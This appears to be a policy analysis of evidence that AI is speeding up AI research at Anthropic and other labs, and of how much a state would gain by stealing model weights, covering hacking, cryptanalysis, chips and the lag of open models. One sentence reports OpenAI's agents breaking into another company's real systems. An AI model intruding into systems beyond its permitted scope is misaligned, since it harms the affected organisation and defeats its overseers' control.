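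Anthropic's August 2026 risk report introduced CoBench, a test built from problems that the company's staff have already solved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model has to find the root cause of each problem, and that Anthropic left out the ones Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The 85% figure is a judgement, and finding the cause of a known fault is only part of research. However, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

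Such tests also quickly stop measuring improvement. On CORE-Bench, in which models reproduce the results of published papers, models went from about 20% success to saturating the test in 15 months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task tests no longer showed improvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

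### Asking the staff

Anthropic's tests for research automation were already inadequate in February 2026, when its *Risk Report* (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6. The model had nearly saturated one internal set of research tasks. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if the score had been below 0.6. Anthropic still concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 technical staff, that the model was far from automating its research and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

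Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Staff found that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

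METR reviewed this argument in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it, and makes several criticisms of the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same.
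- The survey's title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out. The key table asked about abilities they did "not expect to see".
- Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not do the same with the others.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.
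- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's earlier research suggests that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

The last criticism rests partly on a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

METR accepted the "very low" rating on other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Evidence from public use comes late for a security planner, since a spy could have stolen the weights in the meantime. Such evidence may never exist for Model 2, because Anthropic had no plans to release it.

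A larger survey gave a more dramatic result. The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated a median fourfold gain in their output from Mythos Preview. Even if they were right, there is no agreement on how much this would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that reaching its threshold, a doubling of overall progress, would take a gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that fivefold would be enough, and that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold.

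### Counting code

Records of code don't rely on people's memories. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But nine lines from Claude for every line from a person would make engineers ten times as productive only if every line were equally useful and coding were their whole job. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would mean less than a doubling of engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

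The amount of code per person is more informative than Claude's share. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, estimated what that means for research output. Kwa (2026) starts with a standard formula from economics:

gain in researcher's output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

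The gain is 8^0.5 = 2.8 times if coding took half of a researcher's time, and 1.9 times if it took 30%. The formula assumes AI helps only with coding, so the gain would be larger if AI also helped with other work.

The biggest doubt is whether the new code is as good as the old. AI tends to use more lines for the same job, and people now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a diagram of every task in a project. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with important code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. His central guess is about 2.5 times.

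Research speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that, if computing power stays the same, the speed of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. By that rule, researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would make research 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. Anthropic could use its own records to find the share of time spent on coding, which would remove one of the guesses behind this estimate.

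### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers research as well as code and is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

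Claude models were therefore judging how much Claude had done. If they wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people had led, and missed 10% of the work that Claude had led, they would report a true share of 20% as 26%. The February figure offers some reassurance because it was below 10%. Raters with that error rate would have reported at least 10% even if Claude had led nothing, so they must have wrongly credited Claude less often in February. The sharp rise is probably real unless the raters or the kind of work changed in between. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same work.

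Even an accurate share does not directly give the speed of research, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

If Claude does 26% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.74 + 0.026) = 1.3. Even if Claude did its part instantly, the overall speedup would be only 1.35. It depends much more on how much AI helps with the work that people still lead.

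| Speed-up of the 26% that Claude leads | Speed-up of the other 74% | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |

The figure of 1.3 is therefore too low if Claude also helps the people who lead the other projects, which its share of the code suggests it does. It is also too low if researchers can switch from slow kinds of work to kinds that AI has made faster.

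The estimated speed-up could be too high for other reasons. The formula requires the share of time that the tasks took before AI, but some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would have done otherwise. If half of the 26% is such work, the original share was 15% and the speed-up is less than 1.2. People also have to check the results, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If checking takes a fifth of the time that the work used to take, the speed-up falls to 1.2.

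OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret. The company claims that agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work. Taken literally, that would make total output four times what the researchers produce alone. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement, which means it judged that the model helps each researcher less than a very good engineer would. Both can be right if a day of agents' work is worth much less than a day of an engineer's, which is plausible because the agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

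### Measuring the pace of progress

A developer can avoid these conversions by measuring how fast its models improve. In February, Anthropic did this by estimating how much more computing power its previous model would have needed to match the new one. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, though it had low confidence in this.

By August Anthropic had changed its view. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so Anthropic concluded that it had not reached its threshold for automated research. It described the threshold as an early warning. Its greatest worry is research that feeds on itself and multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion in a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that would be three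 to ten times the normal pace of progress.

METR then did its own investigation, placing the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The report's main measurement compares the growth since October 2025 in Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch index with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

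| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the measurement may not apply to messier work because it mainly covers tasks with clear answers.

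This method is slow to detect acceleration. If METR is right, the faster growth was already under way in February, when Anthropic thought progress was steady. A developer needs several new models before it can see that a trend has become steeper, and METR had about a year's worth. Even then, the developer sees only an average, so a pace of 1.9 over the year could mean a constant 1.9 or a rise from 1.0 to 2.8.

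### What would have happened without AI

Faster AI progress does not prove that AI caused the speedup. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Mythos Preview might have appeared to be ahead of the trend because of a fluke, because Anthropic was catching up after a slow period, or because it had trained an unusually large model. A company can make one such jump in model size, but it can't keep growing its models at that rate.

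METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, Lorica reports. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's policy requires progress to be twice as fast as in earlier years and twice as fast as it would have been without AI. On METR's central figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast as in earlier years, which is close to the first requirement. If AI caused 80% of that increase, progress without AI would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times as fast as in earlier years. AI would then have made progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is short of the second requirement.

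Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the evidence differently. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra interprets the policy as requiring progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause, and argues that Anthropic appears to have met both conditions already. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

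The sources disagree about a threshold for the speed of research. None claims that AI can do all of Anthropic's research, but METR warned in May that partial automation is also a concern. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. If choosing the direction had taken a tenth of researchers' time and AI did everything else almost instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast. A test for full automation would still give a negative result, and someone who stole the model's weights and had a few good researchers could get the same speedup.

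### Companies that judge themselves

Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and in August it gave the public less detail than it gave METR. Brinsa reports that the private version of the risk report put the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

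The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so if a rule depends on it, whoever chooses the method effectively decides whether the threshold has been crossed. The company has a lot at stake in that choice because crossing the threshold brings extra duties and attention. Mowshowitz expects a developer to change or ignore its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous. For weight security, a developer could remove much of the temptation to choose a favourable method by acting when the upper end of the interval reaches 2. By METR's figures, Anthropic would have met that condition even if its true pace had been only 1.5.

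Outside reviewers reduce the problem but still depend on the company. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though the companies give it free use of their models. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review, but it removed nothing. In the autumn, it had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, and it would apply to foreign intelligence services too, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for the result.

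### What better evidence would look like

Some improvements are easy to make. METR recommends surveying more people in neutral language, and offering them an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. It also suggests tracking how efficiently the company's methods use computing, and how much the company spends on each input to research. The paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that include how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital, such as chips, instead of labour. A company that automated its research would probably spend a growing share of its budget on computing, and an auditor could check that in the accounts.

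A randomised trial would address causation more directly. Kwa reports that METR could not run a new one because programmers did not want to work without AI. They might agree to use an older model for a few weeks. A company could randomly assign some projects to its newest model and others to the previous one, and repeat this with each new model. If every generation made projects 20% faster, five generations would compound to a speedup of about 2.5 times. Projects would have to be small enough to finish within the trial, so the result would miss some of the effect on long research programmes.

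Developers could also compare their progress on a common scale. OpenAI published the trend in its models' pre-training loss in November, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with the trend for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss also falls when a company simply uses more compute, so an evaluator would also need figures for compute and later training.

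Continuous access would help most with timing. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk staff. If the evaluators could see results for each new model as it finished training, they would not have to reconstruct a year's progress afterwards. Evaluators with the same access at OpenAI and Google could also test whether Anthropic's figure of 1.9 or the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate.

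## Whether high readings mean that stolen weights confer economic and military advantage

A developer could measure its model's abilities perfectly and still not know whether a state would gain much by stealing it. Every trigger considered so far depends on two assumptions, that a model with a high reading is valuable in real work or in war and that a thief who copies the weights gets most of that value. Either could be false on its own. A model might excel at tests that don't resemble any real job, or it might be worth billions to an owner with a million chips but very little to a thief with a thousand.

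### Tests built from paid work

Two tests try to measure economic value directly by giving models work that people are paid to do. For the first, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States, and take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts then compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the experts rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

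*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animating a set of earbuds or redesigning a bathroom from a scanned floor plan. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

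The scores differ so much partly because the tests sample different work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, while the Remote Labor Index includes more design, video and 3D modelling, because reviewers must be able to judge the results by eye. A regulator could therefore conclude that AI was close to replacing professionals or far from it, depending on the test.

Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores came from giving models more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first models tested had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its work.

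Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also provides a rough check on whether a capability index tracks paid work. The table sets Epoch AI's index scores beside success rates on the RLI leaderboard.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 4.2% |
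| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 15.8% |

Models with higher index scores generally complete more projects, but the relationship is loose. Opus 4.5 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro but completed three times as many projects, though the counts were small, at about nine and three. Fable 5 scored only three points higher than GPT-5.5 but completed two and a half times as many projects. If that pattern holds, economic value could rise steeply over a small range of scores, and a trigger set a few points too high would take effect only after much of the increase.

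Task length does worse than the index on this test. METR's method assumes that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding jobs that take people hours.

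Using even a successful model may not save money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every project had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price. The client would also have had to identify the one result in six that was acceptable. Automated checking is not yet accurate enough to do this, since an AI judge rated GPT-5.5's success at 17.9% when human reviewers put it at 6.3%.

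### From test scores to national productivity

Productivity has not visibly jumped, though one might expect it to if models match professionals on most GDPval tasks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Simple arithmetic can reconcile the two. Suppose a worker lets a model try a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. With a 74% success rate, the task takes 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours on average, a saving of 60%. If such tasks fill 30% of the working week, the worker saves 18% of the week. Workers in the occupations GDPval covers earn the equivalent of about a tenth of US GDP. If half of them work this way, the saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × 18% = 0.9% of GDP. Spread over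 three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which could easily go unnoticed amid ordinary variation in the statistics.

The assumption that such tasks fill 30% of the week matters a great deal, because GDPval's tasks are unusually well specified. Each one comes with everything the model needs to know, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context. The test leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with perfect scores would change people's jobs without replacing the workers, who would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

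Tests can also exaggerate ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. The best models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own work when judged by the standards that apply to staff.

Adoption also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change procedures and governments had to change rules. They therefore consider productivity data a lagging indicator and prefer to test models directly.

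Data from the freelance market Upwork show moderate effects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by two UCLA researchers that followed about 50,000 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, and clients gave less weight to freelancers' education and ratings and more to their price. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours, so some of the spending may have moved elsewhere on the platform. Falling demand is also an ambiguous sign of value, because a client who writes a report with a chatbot instead of hiring someone gets the same report for less, but the spending disappears from the data.

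Very capable models can therefore have modest national effects, and those effects are little evidence of what the weights could do in a country that used them well. But a state that stole a model to strengthen its whole economy would face the same slow changes in offices, factories and rules. If those changes take five years and the stolen model is out of date within one, most of the economic benefit will come from later models, which the state would have to build, buy or steal. Broad economic value is therefore a weaker motive for theft than the model's value to its owner suggests.

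Trials within firms would give better evidence on this link. A large company could give a new model to randomly chosen branches, let them reorganise around it, and compare their sales and costs with those of the other branches after a year. Repeating the trial with later models would show whether a ten-point rise on an index predicts any particular gain in output. Until someone does this, a regulator can't confidently estimate the dollar gain from a model with a given reading.

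### Hacking and code-breaking

An intelligence service can benefit from a model without reorganising an economy. A few dozen specialists with one capable system might be enough, particularly for hacking and code-breaking, where the public evidence of military value is strongest.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network has no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a real army or ministry. But the ability is not confined to simulations, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's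 real systems in July 2026.

The clearest case in code-breaking is an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a serious weakness. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the work of breaking a scheme. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

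The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, a hundredth of the budget RAND assigns to a routine operation by a leading state service. A state with the weights could afford to try the same thing on hundreds of other schemes. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no real secrets. The case shows that a model can do work that matters to an intelligence service, but not that any service has gained an advantage from it.

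In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography. On December 5 the two companies issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found and reported to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced restrictions on access to the findings and new safeguards in their models, but did not announce a pause. The reported request suggests that the agency, which protects and breaks codes, takes AI models' cryptographic abilities seriously. Outsiders can't tell how much a foreign service would gain, because the findings are secret.

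Securing the weights is not enough to keep such findings secret. A description of a weakness may be only a few pages long, so a spy could steal it without taking terabytes of weights. A spy who already had the findings would want the weights mainly to look for more. Findings lose value once defenders know about them, as HAWK's withdrawal illustrates, so a developer that quickly reports weaknesses and helps to fix them can reduce what a thief gains.

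AI is well suited to code-breaking and hacking because a program can often check whether an attack works, all the work happens on computers, and one discovery can be useful against many targets. Moving fuel to the front, building missiles and judging an enemy's intentions have none of these features, and there is no comparable public case of a model giving an army a general advantage in those areas. A model with a high general score could therefore warrant SL5 for its hacking ability even if its wider military value remained unproven.

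Armed forces could test a model's wider military value. Several teams could plan the same campaign, half of them using the model, and experienced officers could judge the plans without knowing which teams had used it. The exercise should include an opponent trying to deceive the model. The armed forces would probably keep the results secret, but they could still tell a regulator whether a general capability reading predicts how useful a model is in military planning.

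### What theft adds to ordinary access

Thieves gain only part of a model's value if they could already use it. A foreign company can pay for many leading models by the token, and a foreign spy can do so through a front company. Stolen weights matter most when the owner refuses access, as Anthropic did with Model 2, or when filters block what the user wants to do.

Having its own copy of a model gives an intelligence service other advantages. The model's owner can't read the service's requests, limit its use or cut it off in a crisis. A service planning an attack would value that privacy more than a factory would, so stolen weights are worth more, relative to paid access, for secret military work than for ordinary commerce.

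Free models further reduce the gain from stealing weights. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and they were less capable than the best American ones. A state that only needed moderate hacking ability would have little reason to spend millions on stealing a model.

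### Chips, tools and staff

The number of chips a thief needs to run a stolen model depends heavily on what the model is used for. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at full speed. If it runs at a tenth of that speed while generating text, it produces roughly 160 tokens per second, enough for three agents working at 50 tokens per second each.

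| Use of the stolen model | Agents working at once | A100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking or code-breaking team | 1,000 | about 320 |
| A large research programme | 100,000 | about 32,000 |
| Office work across a national economy | 10 million | about 3.2 million |

Newer chips would reduce all three numbers, and larger models or less efficient software would raise them, but the ratio between the uses would stay the same. Almost any state that could steal the weights could find a few hundred chips, so a chip shortage would not stop a hacking team. Far fewer states could spare millions of chips, and those that could would have to take them from their own AI companies. A chip shortage would therefore limit a thief's economic gains much more than its gains from espionage.

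Stolen weights also come without the software that lets the model use programs, search files and check its own work. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate on GDPval by five percentage points by improving its instructions and making some changes to its tools. A thief could replace much of this software, though. The Center for AI Safety ran its models in coding tools that ordinary developers use, and added only a few parts of its own.

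A company's internal working methods are harder for a thief to replace. Google asks for only SL3 at its acceleration level because it expects the gains to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so stolen weights alone would be less useful.

This reasoning is sound for a thief with no AI industry. It is much weaker for a state whose companies already have similar systems, since they could replace their own model with the stolen one. It also weakens as models improve, because a capable enough model could help build the missing workflows. Google's jump to SL4 for full automation is consistent with this. But the change is likely to be gradual, and a state with good engineers might get most of the benefit well before a model could replace a whole research team.

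A state that steals weights also needs staff to keep thousands of chips running, adapt the model to secret work and notice when its answers are wrong. RAND assumes that its strongest attackers can put a thousand specialists on a single operation, so the strongest states probably have enough people. A smaller state might sell the weights to a stronger one, or trade them for chips or finished intelligence.

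### Know-how as a separate target

The know-how behind a model is the most lasting thing a thief can take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call this "algorithmic insights" and divide it into methods for designing and training models, methods for improving them after the main training, and methods for running them cheaply or getting better answers from them. A thief who takes only the weights therefore lacks some of what makes the owner's service fast and cheap.

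Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model. But such a thief can use the method on every later model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make models more useful. A developer that had stolen it before it became public would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

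Know-how is also harder to protect. It exists in code, documents, meetings and people's heads, and some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop of 20 experts, identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain know-how, and proposed five security levels for it to match the five for weights. The experts rated methods that rely on people, such as getting an employee to talk, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

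Weights and insights don't need the same security level. RAND suggests that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights. But a state that wanted a lasting lead would have good reason to steal both, because it could then use the current model while it built the next one. Strictly protecting only the weights would delay such a state by denying it immediate use of the model, but it could still use stolen insights to train a similar one if it had the chips.

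Know-how can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the training compute and budget. However, the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the computing for the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

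### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model is most useful to a state before that state can get an equally good one without stealing. Open-weight models set an upper limit on that period, because any state can download them. Several recent measurements estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed models.

| What was measured | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
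| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | June 2026 model | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | June 2026 model | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the autumn figures. In 2025 AISI found that open models lagged closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But AISI's later tests compared open models with closed ones from before the jumps of April 2026, and AISI warns that these tests don't predict whether open models will match those jumps as quickly.

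Measuring a gap in months can also make it look smaller than it is. On its general index, Epoch AI equates the average eight-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The article *How far behind are open models?* notes that DeepSeek R1 reached one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview did, but that it is unclear whether this figure describes the gap when the first model came out or when the second one did. A security planner needs to know how long rivals will take to match today's best model, which nobody can measure yet.

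A released model stays ahead of free alternatives for an estimated four to seven months. A thief who stole the model at the start of two months of pre-release testing would have a lead of six to nine months. If the thief then needed two months to get the copy running well, the useful period would fall back to four to seven months. It would be shorter still for a state whose own secret models were better than the best free ones.

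Rivals can distil a smaller model from a stronger one through the stronger model's public service, so some of its abilities spread without theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name distillation from reasoning models as one source of DeepSeek's success. A rival that distils successfully has less to gain from stealing the weights.

However, a thief with the weights could distil the model more thoroughly than one using a paid service. RAND's 2024 figures put the price of output at up to half a cent per thousand tokens, so five trillion tokens from a paid service would cost up to $25 million. That is more than twice the budget of a routine state operation, and the owner might notice use that heavy and block it. With the weights, the thief would pay only for computing and could also see the reasoning that many services hide. The distilled model would need less computing to run, which would ease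 the shortage of chips. Public evidence doesn't settle how much of a leading model's ability survives distillation, particularly on long tasks.

### When a few months are enough

If AI development continues at an ordinary pace, the benefit of stealing a model's weights is temporary. A state six months behind gets a better model than its own, but its researchers reach the same level six months later. After that, the stolen weights are worth little unless the state has used them to do something lasting.

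Some military uses of a stolen model could have lasting effects. A state that spent four months using one to search foreign networks for weaknesses could leave backdoors that might keep working for years after the model was obsolete. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. A theft in the first week would take that time away. Even a short lead could therefore justify SL4 or SL5 for a model exceptionally good at hacking.

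Automated research is a reason to expect longer-lasting gains from theft. Suppose an owner is six months ahead of a rival state, and AI doubles the owner's pace while the rival continues at the normal one. In the next year the owner makes 24 months of normal progress and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from six months to 18. Now suppose the rival steals the model at the start, catches up immediately, and uses it to advance at one and a half times the normal pace. It makes 18 months of progress that year and ends up only six months behind. The rival is then 12 months further along than it would have been without the theft, which is twice the original gap, and the benefit is still growing.

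The example assumes, as Google's argument for SL4 does, that the thief has enough computing power. If the rival had too few chips to test the model's ideas and stayed at the normal pace, it would make 12 months of progress and end the year 12 months behind, having gained only the original six months from the theft.

The reply is therefore convincing if the thief is a strong state with plenty of chips, and unconvincing otherwise. It also supports a trigger based on automated research more than one based on general usefulness, because such a state could apply the model to research at once, within a few companies, but would need years to spread it through an economy.

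An experiment could reduce much of the uncertainty about what a thief would gain from stolen weights. A developer could give a skilled outside team a copy of an older model's weights in a secure facility, with a fixed number of chips but none of its internal tools or documents. The team would have three months to make the model as useful as possible, and evaluators would compare the results with what the developer's own staff achieved with the same model. If the team reached 90% of the developer's results in two weeks, a thief's lack of the workflows that Google distinguishes from the model would offer little protection. If it reached only 40% after three months, the developer would have reason to spend more on protecting its know-how. Repeating the experiment with 300 chips and then 30,000 would help show which states could gain enough to justify an operation at OC5.
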